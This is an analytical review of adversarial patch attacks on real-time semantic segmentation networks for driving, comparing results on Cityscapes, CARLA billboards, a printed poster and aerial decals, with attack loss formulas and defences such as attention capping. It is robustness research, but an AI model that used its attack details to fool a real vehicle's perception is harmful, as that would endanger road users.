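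The fast networks can differ from one another as much as they differ from PSPNet, the slow one. With the largest EOT patch, BiSeNet is 34 percentage points behind DDRNet and 34 ahead of PSPNet. With the largest fixed patch, BiSeNet and DDRNet keep 9% and 14%, much closer to PSPNet's zero than to ICNet's 47%.

In one case, the faster networks kept more of their accuracy. Gittings and colleagues timed DDRNet at 116 frames a second, ICNet at 87 and BiSeNet at 73 on a single machine, and the three withstood the single EOT patch in Pisa in the same order. The order changed under other attacks, with ICNet last against two patches and first against the generator.

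In the Surrey group's main comparison, ICNet keeps 41%, DDRNet 34% and BiSeNet 25% under the attack that hurt each network most. That is a much narrower spread than the 35% to 69% from Pisa, and a better attack could change even this order. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) similarly concludes, from a wider set of attacks, that different segmentation models are often vulnerable to different attacks, so a fair test needs several strong ones. PSPNet's collapse shows that being large and slow doesn't protect a network, but it isn't evidence that speed does.

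In Nesti and colleagues' only comparison of lightweight networks with a heavy one, the heavy one was more vulnerable to patches. Yet Qaseem and colleagues, who later presented the very small network EGRNet, cite that study as having shown that lightweight networks are "particularly vulnerable" to them. They also cite it in support of the idea that depthwise separable convolutions, a common way to make networks lighter, improve robustness. Nesti and colleagues did not compare types of convolution, and the only network they tested with a backbone built from depthwise separable convolutions, BiSeNet, was the weakest of the three fast networks against a single patch.

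## Attacks from a distance and the part played by image context

A patch is dangerous mainly because it changes labels outside the area it covers. In the Pisa experiments, patches caused errors in every class in BiSeNet and PSPNet, while the errors in DDRNet and ICNet stayed closer to the patch. Rossolini and colleagues suspect that context modules spread the errors. The idea goes back to Nakka and Salzmann (2020), who in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* altered one part of a street image and measured how the labels changed in another.

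### Removing cars by altering the road

Nakka and Salzmann split the Cityscapes classes into static ones, such as road, building, pole and sky, and dynamic ones, meaning people and vehicles. The attacker may alter only static pixels. The aim is to give every dynamic pixel the label of the nearest static class, so that a car turns into road and the label map still looks plausible. For each image, the attack looks for the noise δ that minimises

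Σ_{j in F} J(target label, f(x + M⊙δ)_j) + Σ_{j not in F} J(original label, f(x + M⊙δ)_j)

where J is cross-entropy, F is the set of pixels to fool, and M is 1 where the attacker may alter the image and 0 elsewhere. M and F never overlap, which makes the attack indirect. The first sum pulls the cars and people towards their new labels, and the second holds everything else in place. More than 98% of the other pixels kept their labels.

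This is a white-box digital attack with new noise for each image, so it provides little evidence about posters, but it is a good way to test how far influence travels inside a network.

None of the five networks is a real-time design. FCN, an early fully convolutional network, has no context module. DRN enlarges its receptive field with dilated convolutions, PSPNet uses pyramid pooling, and PSANet and DANet use forms of attention that link each position to all the others. All but DRN share a ResNet backbone, so the context module is the most obvious difference between those four. However, they came with published weights, so their training may differ too.

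The attack stops once its success rate, the share of dynamic pixels that take the target label, reaches 90%. With changes to each pixel limited to 1% of the brightness range, it succeeded on 29% of dynamic pixels in FCN, 56% in DRN, 79% in DANet and 85% in both PSPNet and PSANet.

Nakka and Salzmann then kept the noise at least d pixels away from every dynamic object, in images of 512 by 1024 pixels, and allowed much larger changes:

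| Network | Source of context | d = 0 | d = 50 | d = 100 | d = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | none added | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN | dilated convolution | 86% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet | attention | 90% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet | pyramid pooling | 90% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | attention | 90% | 71% | 65% | 47% |

A gap of 50 pixels, a twentieth of the image's width, almost completely protects FCN, but in PSANet, noise 150 pixels away still changes the labels of nearly half of the dynamic pixels. A larger gap also leaves the attacker fewer pixels to alter, so the drop in attack success along each row reflects both the greater distance and the smaller area. The comparison between networks is fairer because the same restriction applies to all of them.

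PSPNet resisted attacks better when the limit applied to the total change instead of the change at each pixel. Attacks on it then succeeded 23% of the time at a distance of 100 pixels and never at 150, where attacks on PSANet still succeeded 44% of the time. Although PSPNet's pooling links every pixel to every other, a link can be too weak for an attacker to use.

The attack also works when confined to small areas. Nakka and Salzmann divided the static region into blocks of 60 by 120 pixels, added a penalty that pushes the noise in whole blocks to zero, and kept only the most useful blocks. When they altered only 5% of the static region, the attack succeeded on 44% of dynamic pixels in PSANet, 21% in PSPNet and DANet, 4.5% in DRN and 1% in FCN. Each pattern worked on one stored image from one viewpoint and nobody printed it, so the experiment doesn't support their conclusion that a small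 sticker could make a network miss cars and people.

Nakka and Salzmann's last attack is closer to a patch. They learned one fixed pattern from 100 images, tested it in the centre of 400 others, and counted any changed label as a success. A pattern covering 9% of the image changed the labels of 18% of all pixels in FCN, 28% in DRN, 42% in DANet, 83% in PSPNet and 90% in PSANet. These figures include the pixels under the pattern. Even if all of those changed in FCN, labels must also have changed across another 9% of the image, so the damage to FCN was small but not, as they describe it, confined to the attacked area.

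Sensitivity to indirect attacks follows the amount of context a network uses more closely than it follows accuracy. The paper concludes that more accurate networks are more sensitive, but its clean scores fit this poorly. DANet and DRN are both easier to attack from a distance than FCN, though DANet is barely more accurate (0.67 against 0.66) and DRN is less accurate (0.64).

### How one activation reaches every pixel

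In theory, the size of a pixel's receptive field follows from the layers alone. The toy network in the description of PIDNet, with three layers and a stride of 1, has a field seven positions wide. If neighbouring features sit s pixels apart and each has a field r pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide falls within the field of at most

⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

features in each direction. *PatchGuard* (2020), a defence for image classifiers, relies on this kind of limit: a small field means that a patch can corrupt only a few features. It gives the field of ResNet-50, a common backbone, as 483 pixels square. In an image 1,024 pixels wide with a feature every 8 pixels, a patch 204 pixels wide could then touch 86 of the 128 columns of features. With a field of 65 pixels, it could touch only 34.

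Most of the receptive field has little influence on the output. In the toy network, the two outermost positions account for only 2 of the 27 routes to the output. This would explain why FCN resists noise 50 pixels away, even though a receptive field the size of ResNet-50's extends about 240 pixels in each direction.

The effective receptive field accounts for how strongly each input pixel influences the output. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*, measure it by computing how much the output at the centre of the image responds to a small change in each pixel, averaged over 1,000 images. Their formula sums the gradients of the class probabilities, which would always give zero because the probabilities sum to 1, so they presumably used the network's raw scores instead. The effective receptive field was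 small in a convolutional network, larger in a transformer with local attention, and almost as large as the image in one with global attention.

Global average pooling lets a patch affect distant pixels directly. Suppose a feature has the value 1 at all 512 positions of a 16 by 32 map, the size of DDRNet's coarsest map for a full Cityscapes image. A patch covering 2% of the image takes up about ten of those positions. If it raises the feature to 50 there, the average over the map goes from 1 to (502 + 500)/512, or 1.96. The module then passes this average to every position. Averaging dilutes the patch's effect in proportion to its share of the area, so the patch has to produce very large activations to compensate. Effective patches seem to do this. Rossolini and colleagues found that the more harmful their patches were, the more unusually large activations they caused.

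Self-attention doesn't dilute in the same way. Each position computes a query, a key and a value from its features. The network compares every query with every key and mixes the values accordingly:

M = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), y = MV

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns each row of scores into weights that sum to 1. Take 100 positions, one of them under a patch, and let the other 99 have a score of 0. If the patch also scores 0, it gets 1% of the weight. At a score of 5 it gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 99), or 60%, and at 8 it gets 97%. A patch whose key scores highly against most queries can therefore replace most of the information at most positions. In the attention maps that Yuan and colleagues drew, regions of a clean image mainly influenced related regions, while an adversarial patch influenced everything.

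Attention also gives an attacker more precise control than a whole-image average, because it computes a separate mixture of features for each position. The average is the same at every position, so an attacker can use it to shift labels across the image but would struggle to affect two pedestrians differently.

Distant pixels also matter because networks learn during training which things occur together. In *IPatch*, Mirsky (2021) gives the example that water makes a network more confident that it sees a boat. Mirsky optimised patches to change the label of a chosen region elsewhere in street images from the CamVid dataset. Across five architectures and eight backbones, the patches succeeded up to 93% of the time on average. However, Mirsky let the patches take values outside the normal pixel range, so a printer could not reproduce them.

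### Erasing a class

Rossolini and colleagues ran targeted attacks on the three fast networks. They either replaced road with sidewalk (pavement) or replaced every pixel of a class with the nearest other class, as Nakka and Salzmann did. For single images, they used two patches with the same total area as one of 300 by 600 pixels, because a single patch rarely succeeded. They then tried to make universal patches, which have to work on the whole validation set. The table gives the IoU of the attacked class before and after optimisation:

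| Patch made for | Attack | ICNet | BiSeNet | DDRNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image | road → sidewalk | 0.96 / 0.81 | 0.96 / 0.07 | 0.97 / 0.00 |
| | sidewalk → nearest | 0.77 / 0.12 | 0.78 / 0.47 | 0.84 / 0.08 |
| | pedestrian → nearest | 0.48 / 0.19 | 0.56 / 0.30 | 0.65 / 0.26 |
| | car → nearest | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.86 / 0.44 | 0.90 / 0.30 |
| All images | road → sidewalk | 0.98 / 0.94 | 0.98 / 0.37 | 0.98 / 0.12 |
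| | sidewalk → nearest | 0.84 / 0.71 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.90 / 0.52 |
| | pedestrian → nearest | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.85 / 0.70 | 0.89 / 0.88 |

The single-image figures are averages over 100 attacks. DDRNet, which kept the most accuracy against one untargeted EOT patch, no longer identifies any of the road. ICNet still identifies most of the road but misses most of the sidewalk. A network's rank in the untargeted tests therefore poorly predicts which classes an attacker can remove.

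Universal patches do much less harm, except when they turn road into sidewalk. An untargeted attack succeeds at a pixel if the model assigns any of 18 wrong labels, and it can skip difficult pixels and do its damage elsewhere. A targeted attack must produce one particular label at each attacked pixel without changing the labels of any other pixels. A universal targeted patch must do this in every image with the same pattern, even though pedestrians differ in number, position and appearance, and the nearest class, which supplies the replacement label, may be road in one image and wall in the next. Road is an easier target because it fills much the same part of most Cityscapes images and the replacement label is always sidewalk.

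Rossolini and colleagues argue that if an attack on single images doesn't bring the IoU close to zero, there is "no hope" for a universal version. The results for pedestrians are consistent with this. But success on single images doesn't guarantee that a universal attack will work. DDRNet's IoU for sidewalks falls to 0.08 with patches made for single images, but only to 0.52 with a universal patch.

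*Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017) describes a single noise pattern, covering the whole image, that removes all pedestrians and leaves the other labels mostly unchanged. This noise alters the pedestrians' own pixels, while a patch has to act through the network's context. The 0.88 for pedestrians in DDRNet may also be partly due to a weak search, since the Surrey group later found much stronger untargeted patches for DDRNet than the Pisa method had produced.

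### Does less context mean more robustness?

Nakka and Salzmann's results and PSPNet's collapse in the tests by Nesti and colleagues both fit the idea that context makes a network vulnerable. The three fast networks fit it less well. They also pool over the whole image, so a patch can affect every pixel, yet they kept more of their accuracy than PSPNet against EOT patches of every size. With the two smaller patches, though, BiSeNet's mIoU was only three to six points higher than PSPNet's.

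How strongly the context branch carries a distant patch's influence may matter more than whether it carries it at all. Fast networks merge this branch with a detail branch that has a narrower view, which could dilute the patch's influence. But BiSeNet also has a detail branch, and a single patch damaged it badly. Rossolini and colleagues describe BiSeNet as using self-attention, but the module they refer to only reweights channels using a global average and never compares positions, so self-attention does not explain the damage.

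A controlled test would keep the backbone, training images and resolution the same and train versions of one network that differ only in their context module: one version without it, one with a module limited to nearby positions, and one with a module that covers the whole image. The test would expose each version to several strong attacks and a random patch, and count the errors by distance from the patch.

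Yuan and colleagues first compared separate networks on ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes with 150 classes, using a patch of 150 by 150 pixels in a corner of the image. The attacker tries to make the network replace each class in the image with one that isn't there. The score is the mIoU between the network's output and the attacker's chosen map, so a higher score means a more successful attack. Among three networks that share the UPerNet decoder, the attacker scored 6% against a convolutional backbone, 21% against a transformer backbone with local attention, and 79% against one with global attention.

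UPerNet itself includes pyramid pooling, so whole-image pooling alone gave this attacker very little control. Attention also seems to matter more than whether the backbone is a transformer, although the backbones compared differ in other ways too. The score was 10% for PoolFormer, which replaces a transformer's attention with simple pooling, and 40% for a convolutional network with global attention added.

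Yuan and colleagues then limited attention within the same network. They replaced each attention score A with

A′ = ½ × (A / (1 + |A|) + 1) × log((N − 1) × T / (1 − T))

where N is the number of positions. This keeps A′ between zero and the logarithm, and after the softmax no single position can have a weight above T, which they set to 0.3. They also dropped half of the weights at random, both in training and in use. In an ablation on SegFormer, the cap alone lowered the attacker's score from 49% to 34%, while the random dropping alone lowered it only to 47%.

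They also ran an untargeted attack on Cityscapes with a patch of 100 by 100 pixels. The table gives mIoU against the true labels, so here a high score means a robust network:

| Network | Attention | Clean | With patch | Clean, limited attention | With patch, limited attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlocal | global | 76.1% | 25.5% | 75.9% | 35.6% |
| SegFormer | global | 78.6% | 23.6% | 78.0% | 32.7% |
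| SeMask | local | 79.1% | 37.8% | 78.1% | 51.0% |
| UPerNet with Swin | local | 78.9% | 35.6% | 77.8% | 48.3% |

Limiting attention raises scores under attack by 9 to 13 points and lowers scores on clean images by at most 1.1 points. This is better evidence than a comparison of unrelated networks, and it suggests that part of the damage comes through attention. All four networks still lose at least a third of their clean score under attack. One reason may be that the cap applies to each position separately. If a patch covers 10 of 100 positions, and those 10 reach the maximum attention score while the rest stay at zero, the patch still gets 82% of the attention weight.

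The cap may also make the attack harder to optimise without removing the weakness. The slope of A / (1 + |A|) is 1 / (1 + |A|)², so at a score of 8 the attacker's gradient through this step is 81 times smaller than at zero. Yuan and colleagues tried ten attacks, four aimed at the attention mechanism, and limited attention helped against all ten. However, nearly all of these attacks follow gradients, so the smaller gradients could make them harder to optimise too.

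Wide context can make a model more robust in some settings. Yuan and colleagues cite an earlier study of image classifiers in which global attention was more robust than local attention to noise spread over the whole image. They suggest that a classifier needs only one correct answer and can rely on parts of the image that the noise has damaged less. A segmentation network has to label every pixel, and a patch leaves most of the image clean, so wide context mainly lets the patch disrupt the labels of pixels outside it.

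The cap limits how much weight one position can have but not how far away it can be, and it does not affect pooling, which the three fast networks use to gather context. DDRNet would suit the missing experiment because its designers already trained it with and without its pooling module, DAPPM. Attacking both versions would test the effect of context while leaving speed almost unchanged, since DAPPM takes very little time to run.

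## Patches in a driving simulator and on a printed poster

After their tests on Cityscapes photographs, Nesti and colleagues put patches on billboards in CARLA, then printed one and drove towards it. They attacked ICNet, BiSeNet and DDRNet again but left out PSPNet because they were interested in real-time networks. The results therefore allow comparisons only among the fast networks.

### Fitting the patch to a billboard

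CARLA gives the exact position and orientation of the camera and of every object. The *scene-specific attack* uses this information to make a patch for one billboard in one place. For each training image, it works out where the billboard's corners appear and warps the patch to fit between them. A point p on the billboard is mapped to a pixel in two steps:

p′ = T₂ × T₁ × p, then pixel = K × p′

T₁ converts positions on the billboard into positions in the simulated town, T₂ converts those into positions relative to the camera, and K projects them onto the image, where distant things look smaller.

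With CARLA's default 90-degree field of view and an image 2,048 pixels wide, an object X metres wide and Z metres ahead spans 1,024 × X / Z pixels. (This corrects the formula for K in the supplementary material by Nesti and colleagues, which omits a factor of 2.) A billboard 3.75 metres high and 7.5 metres wide, facing the camera from 20 metres away, covers 192 by 384 pixels, or 3.5% of the image, about the same as the middle-sized Cityscapes patch. At 40 metres it covers 0.9%.

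If the billboard instead runs along the roadside, with its near edge 10 metres ahead and its far edge 17.5 metres ahead, the near edge is 384 pixels tall and the far edge 219, so the billboard appears as a trapezoid. EOT, as the group used it, only moves, resizes or rotates a rectangle, which never produces this shape. The scene-specific attack does, but otherwise uses the same optimisation loop as on Cityscapes, with random noise, brightness and contrast but no random placement.

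The extra precision makes more work for the attacker, who has to choose the place in advance, photograph it from many viewpoints and know the camera's position each time.

### One billboard in three scenes

Nesti and colleagues added three billboards to one of CARLA's built-in towns. For each billboard, they optimised patches on 150 patch-free images taken from random positions nearby. They then imported the finished patch into the simulator, which drew it on the billboard with the same lighting and perspective as the rest of the street. They tested it on 100 images per scene. The patch measured 3.75 by 7.5 metres and had 150 by 300 pixels.

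The group first had to retrain the networks on 600 simulated images, because CARLA's streets look different from those in Cityscapes. Even so, the networks scored only 0.47 to 0.64 in the three scenes without a patch, partly because the group kept all the Cityscapes classes, although some never appear in the simulated town and usually score zero. This also makes attacks look weaker when measured in points. If 5 of 19 classes always score zero, an average loss of 19 points across the other 14 classes becomes a loss of 14 points across all 19. The share of accuracy kept doesn't change, because the zeros shrink the scores with and without the patch by the same factor.

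The table gives the mIoU for each type of patch. The last column is the accuracy kept under the scene-specific attack.

| Scene | Network | Random | Without EOT | EOT | Scene-specific | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ICNet | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 94% |
| | BiSeNet | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 70% |
| | DDRNet | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 90% |
| 2 | ICNet | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 95% |
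| | BiSeNet | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 97% |
| | DDRNet | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 79% |
| 3 | ICNet | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 94% |
| | BiSeNet | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 96% |
| | DDRNet | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 91% |

Only the attacks on BiSeNet in scene 1 and DDRNet in scene 2 do much damage, each lowering the model's score by 13 points. The other seven attacks lower scores by between two and six points.

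Patches made without EOT were the strongest on Cityscapes but had almost no effect in the simulator, where they lowered DDRNet's score by at most one point and no network's by more than two. We can therefore infer very little about billboards from the digital results for fixed patches.

With one billboard, the scene-specific attack beats EOT in only four of nine cases, although Rossolini and colleagues write that it does so in every setting. Four other cases are ties, and EOT is slightly better against DDRNet in scene 3. A difference of one point may well be due to chance, since each score comes from one patch and 100 views of the same place.

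The ranking of the networks changes again here. Averaged over the scenes, ICNet keeps 94% of its accuracy, BiSeNet 88% and DDRNet 87%. DDRNet, which kept the most accuracy against EOT patches on Cityscapes, loses at least five points in every scene, while ICNet never loses more than four. The ranking doesn't follow speed either, since DDRNet was the fastest of the three in the Surrey group's timings and BiSeNet the slowest.

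An attacker without the network's weights can do almost no damage in the simulator. When Nesti and colleagues tested each patch on the two networks it wasn't optimized for, scores stayed within about a point of those for a random patch. Some transferred patches had done more harm on Cityscapes.

The group also varied the patch's size and resolution in scene 1, with ICNet as the target. Larger patches did more damage. At a fixed physical size, both very few and very many pixels weakened the attack. With too few, the attacker has little to adjust. With too many, each patch pixel appears smaller than a pixel of the camera image, so detail is lost. The group suggests matching the apparent size of the patch pixels to that of the camera pixels. For a 7.5-metre billboard with 300 pixels across, the sizes match when the camera is about 26 metres away.

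### Two billboards

Rossolini and colleagues then used two billboards per scene, each with a full-size patch. This doubled the total patch area, whereas their two-patch test on Cityscapes kept it the same.

| Scene | Network | Random | EOT | Scene-specific | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ICNet | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 91% |
| | BiSeNet | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 59% |
| | DDRNet | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 81% |
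| 2 | ICNet | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 95% |
| | BiSeNet | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 96% |
| | DDRNet | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 81% |
| 3 | ICNet | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 84% |
| | BiSeNet | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 95% |
| | DDRNet | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 88% |

Compared with one billboard, the scene-specific attack now causes a larger drop in five cases, the same drop in three, and a smaller drop in one (DDRNet in scene 2). BiSeNet loses 16 points in scene 1 but still only two in each of the other scenes, so the billboards' position matters at least as much as their number.

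Correct placement matters much more with two billboards. On average, the scene-specific attack lowers the score by seven points and EOT by only one, compared with six and five for one billboard. This is probably because two patches made to work together need to appear in the right positions relative to each other, and random placement doesn't optimize them for that.

### Ten more situations

Three scenes are too few to show how often a billboard attack works. The later *CARLA-GEAR* (Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source tool that builds test sets for physical patches in CARLA. Its ready-made sets cover ten situations: six with one billboard, three with two, and one with a patch on the back of a truck ahead of the car. Each situation has 50 test images in three versions, one with a patch made for the network, one with a random patch and one with no patch. The traffic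 and viewpoints are identical across versions, so any difference in results comes from the patch.

For segmentation, the group tested DDRNet and BiSeNet with scene-specific patches. In six of the ten situations, including the truck, the patches had no large effect on DDRNet's mIoU. The truck result is notable because the truck's patch sits straight ahead of the camera, much like the patches pasted into Cityscapes.

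Nesti and colleagues also tried five weather settings with the sun behind the camera, to its side and in front of it. The networks did slightly worse at sunset even with a random patch, but the weather made little difference to the attacks. The researchers left out night, fog and heavy rain, which were too unlike the networks' training images.

The group warns that standard scores can miss damage, because in its object detection tests the usual score barely moved although the patches visibly affected the output. It also notes that CARLA's streets are less varied than real ones and still look different from photographs. Others have since used the tool, though not always for segmentation. *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) uses one of its billboard scenes to test a defence for object detectors.

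### The poster outdoors

For the outdoor trial, Nesti and colleagues mounted an action camera on a car's dashboard and collected 1,000 images in the streets of their city. They chose ICNet as the target because it worked well on these images without retraining. The images had no labels, so they treated ICNet's predictions as the ground truth. They then used EOT to optimise a patch that would change those predictions, and printed it as a 1-by-2-metre poster, along with a random poster of the same size.

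The optimised poster changed the labels over a sizeable area around it, but the random poster did not. Parts of the image far from the poster kept their labels. The affected area grew as the car approached, as it did in CARLA.

Rossolini and colleagues measured the effect in a series of frames. They painted the poster white in each frame, ran ICNet again, and counted the pixels outside the poster whose labels changed. The share was below 15% in the earlier frames, which could still be serious because a pedestrian usually fills far less than 15% of an image. The comparison is imperfect, since a white rectangle may change some labels by itself.

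The outdoor trial was very small, with one network and one optimised poster. The group had no labelled images, so they could not calculate mIoU or the accuracy kept. They also did not try the scene-specific attack outdoors, because they lacked the geometric measurements it needs. The trial was small partly because they needed a street corner with light traffic where ICNet worked well, and because large rigid prints are expensive.

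The poster was also small, with a fourteenth of the area of the simulated billboards. With the same camera, it would fill as much of the image from 8 metres as one of those billboards does from 30. Nesti and colleagues point out that legal roadside billboards are often larger and warn that such attacks could be a real threat. In the main paper, however, they conclude that the weak results make the practical relevance of these attacks questionable.

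### Other physical attacks

Few physical trials of attacks on camera segmentation are known. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) describes the area as less explored than attacks on classifiers and object detectors. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) gives only two examples: the Pisa billboards and Mirsky's IPatch, whose patches a printer cannot reproduce.

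Researchers have attacked traffic-sign recognition and object detection with projected light and shadows. Other attacks alter the camera lens. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) uses a sticker with dots to fool image classifiers, and *Adversarial Camera Patch* (2023) uses a translucent patch to fool object detectors. A lens sticker would be worth testing on segmentation because it stays in the same part of every image, and patches in a fixed position ruined DDRNet's predictions on Cityscapes. However, the attacker would have to reach the camera, and a sticker on the lens would be too blurred to carry a detailed pattern.

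The most thorough recent work with printed patches, *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026), uses decals on vehicle roofs to hide the vehicles from segmentation networks in aerial images. The main target was SegFormer-B0. The researchers printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to find out what their printer could reproduce, then limited the patch to those colours. This patch worked better than one with an evenly spaced set of colours on three of six standard segmentation networks, so a printer's limited colour range doesn't necessarily weaken a patch.

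The attack worked much better at short distances in the simulated images. With the camera pointing almost straight down, it succeeded 69% of the time from 19 to 30 metres up, but only 4% of the time from 50 to 63 metres.

The test with real printed decals found no effect, but it could only rule out success rates above 13.3%. The rate in simulation was 12.1%, so the printed decals may have worked as well as the simulated ones.

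### Robust networks or weak attacks?

Nesti and colleagues interpret their results as a sign that segmentation networks are fairly robust to real-world patches. This is reasonable, because most attacks lowered scores by only a few points even though the attacker had the network's weights, a better loss function than earlier work and, in CARLA, exact patch placement.

They contrast this with classifiers and object detectors, which they regard as easier to fool. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) does report high success rates for printed patches against detectors. But physical tests are often hard to compare. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) argues that many present isolated successes, which hide how often a patch fails. In the aerial study, detectors were harder to fool than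 segmentation networks. Shrestha and colleagues found that no patch raised a detector's failure rate by more than 2.6 percentage points over a control decal of the same size, while the largest increase for a segmentation network was 59.6 points.

Alternatively, the attacks may have been too weak. The Surrey group's digital results showed that a different search can halve the accuracy DDRNet keeps. Shrestha and colleagues give a clearer example. They attacked two networks with the same decoder but different backbones, one convolutional (ConvNeXt) and one that uses local attention (Swin). The optimisation of the first Swin patch failed, with its loss rising when it should have been falling. That patch succeeded 0.5% of the time, against 0.3% for an unoptimised decal, which made the network look immune.

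The researchers changed the loss so that pixels the network classified with high confidence still produced a useful gradient. They also changed how they stored the patch's ink choices. The success rate rose to 5.9% against Swin and from 12.5% to 16.2% against ConvNeXt. Swin therefore still looks harder to attack, though there was only one run per network.

A further experiment in the same paper points to a third explanation, which I find the most convincing fit for the Pisa results.

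Shrestha and colleagues made a separate decal for each of 24 images and compared them with a single decal meant for all vehicles and viewpoints. The table shows the share of vehicle pixels outside the decal that SegFormer-B0 stopped recognising.

| Decal | Any colours | Printable colours and design |
|---|---|---|
| Made for one image | 47.0% | 26.2% |
| Made for all images | 6.5% | 3.0% |

The network can make errors far from the decal, but the damage stays local mostly because one pattern has to work on every image. Rossolini and colleagues saw something similar on Cityscapes, where targeted patches made for single images did far more harm than universal ones.

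This gives a car some protection, because a printed poster can't change as the car approaches. But an attacker may not need the patch to work from every view. *AdvScene* (2026) notes that, even with EOT, a finished patch's effect still depends on the camera's path, its distance and the surrounding scene. An average over 100 viewpoints can hide a few in which the patch does serious damage.

A fairer test in CARLA would compare patches made for a single viewpoint, a short stretch of road and the whole scene, using several optimisers for each. If even the single-viewpoint patches failed, that would be good evidence that the network is robust. If only the whole-scene patches failed, the protection would come from the car's movement, and a slow or stationary car would be less protected.

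## Patches across PIDNet sizes and other networks

The Pisa experiments compared networks of different designs, so they couldn't separate the effect of size or speed from that of other differences between the networks. PIDNet comes in three sizes that share one three-branch design. In *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025) attacked all three, along with ICNet, BiSeNet V1, BiSeNet V2 and SegFormer. They made one patch for each of the seven networks and tried every patch on every network. They included SegFormer, which is not a real-time network, to compare a transformer with the six convolutional networks.

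### Making the patches

Each patch measures 200 by 200 pixels, 1.9% of a Cityscapes image, and always sits in the exact centre. The loss is a simpler version of the split loss from Pisa and counts only the pixels that the network still labels correctly:

L = −(1/|Ω|) × Σ log p, summed over the pixels in Ω

where Ω is the set of correct pixels outside the patch and p the probability the network gives to the right class. After each batch of images, every value in the patch moves by 0.005 in whichever direction raises L, however steep the slope, and the program clips it to the range from 0 to 1.

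Shekhar and colleagues call this a form of EOT, but they apply the random changes to the street image rather than the patch. They scale each training image by a factor of 0.5 to 2, crop it to 1024 by 1024 pixels and sometimes flip it before pasting in the patch. They argue that the patch should work in its standard form regardless of how the camera view changes. On a real road, however, the patch's own size and angle would change in the camera's view. These patches are therefore closest to the fixed ones from Pisa, which were very effective on Cityscapes but had almost no effect on simulated billboards.

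The table gives the mIoU on the 500 validation images, ordered by accuracy kept.

| Network | Random patch | Own patch | Points lost | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 0.656 | 0.620 | 3.5 | 95% |
| BiSeNet V1 | 0.711 | 0.651 | 6.1 | 91% |
| PIDNet-S | 0.865 | 0.779 | 8.6 | 90% |
| PIDNet-L | 0.900 | 0.791 | 10.8 | 88% |
| PIDNet-M | 0.862 | 0.732 | 13.0 | 85% |
| SegFormer | 0.812 | 0.449 | 36.3 | 55% |
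| BiSeNet V2 | 0.684 | 0.299 | 38.5 | 44% |

BiSeNet V2, which has the highest published frame rate of the seven models, did worst, and the slow SegFormer did second worst, so speed doesn't predict the order. The general layout doesn't predict it either, since BiSeNet V1 and V2 both have a detail branch and a context branch, but V1 lost 6 points and V2 lost 38.

The attack was probably weak against several of these networks. With a fixed patch of about the same area, Nesti and colleagues left ICNet with 77% of its accuracy and BiSeNet V1 with 62%, compared with 95% and 91% here. The weights and scoring differ, but the set-up is also a likely cause. The patch fills 3.8% of a training square and 1.9% of a full test image, so its share of any whole-image average is half as large in testing. The small losses at the top of the table are best read as a lower limit on the damage a patch can do.

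### Three sizes of PIDNet

PIDNet-M has roughly the same layout as PIDNet-S but twice as many channels. It needs about four times the computation and runs at 40 frames a second, compared with 93 for PIDNet-S. It also loses more points to its patch, 13.0 compared with 8.6, so the smaller, faster network looks more robust based on this pair alone.

PIDNet-L is deeper than PIDNet-M and slower still, at 31 frames a second, but it loses fewer points (10.8). It also uses a different context module (DAPPM instead of PAPPM), so size is not the only difference between the two networks. PIDNet-M did worst of the three, so the results show no steady trend with size.

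Each result comes from one patch and one optimisation run. PIDNet-L's score fell slowly until about the 15th of 30 passes through the training images, then fell faster, so stopping halfway would have made the model look more robust. Shekhar and colleagues say longer training would bring little because the curves had flattened by the end, but the faster drop midway through PIDNet-L's run makes this less reassuring. Without repeated runs, it is hard to tell whether a gap of two to four points between sizes reflects a real difference in robustness.

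The mIoU also doesn't show differences between classes. On the training images, the road and sidewalk classes deteriorated badly in PIDNet-S and PIDNet-L but much less in PIDNet-M. A car that relies mainly on finding the road might therefore be better off with PIDNet-M, even though its mIoU fell the most. Sky and vegetation hardly deteriorated in any of the three, though PIDNet-L began to lose some sky late in the run.

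### Had PIDNet seen the test images?

The PIDNet scores that Shekhar and colleagues report with a random patch are too high. They measured 86.5% for PIDNet-S, 86.2% for PIDNet-M and 90.0% for PIDNet-L, even though the patch covered part of the image. Xu and colleagues give validation scores of only 78.8%, 79.9% and 80.9% for the same models on their code page.

A later study of the same networks found even higher scores without a patch (87.0%, 86.8% and 90.4%), so leaving out the pixels under the patch can't explain the gap. A lenient way of calculating mIoU can't easily explain it either, because it should have raised the other networks' scores too. BiSeNet V2 scored 69.1% without a patch in that later study, below the 72.6% its designers reported on the test set, and ICNet's 65.6% is slightly below its published 67.7%.

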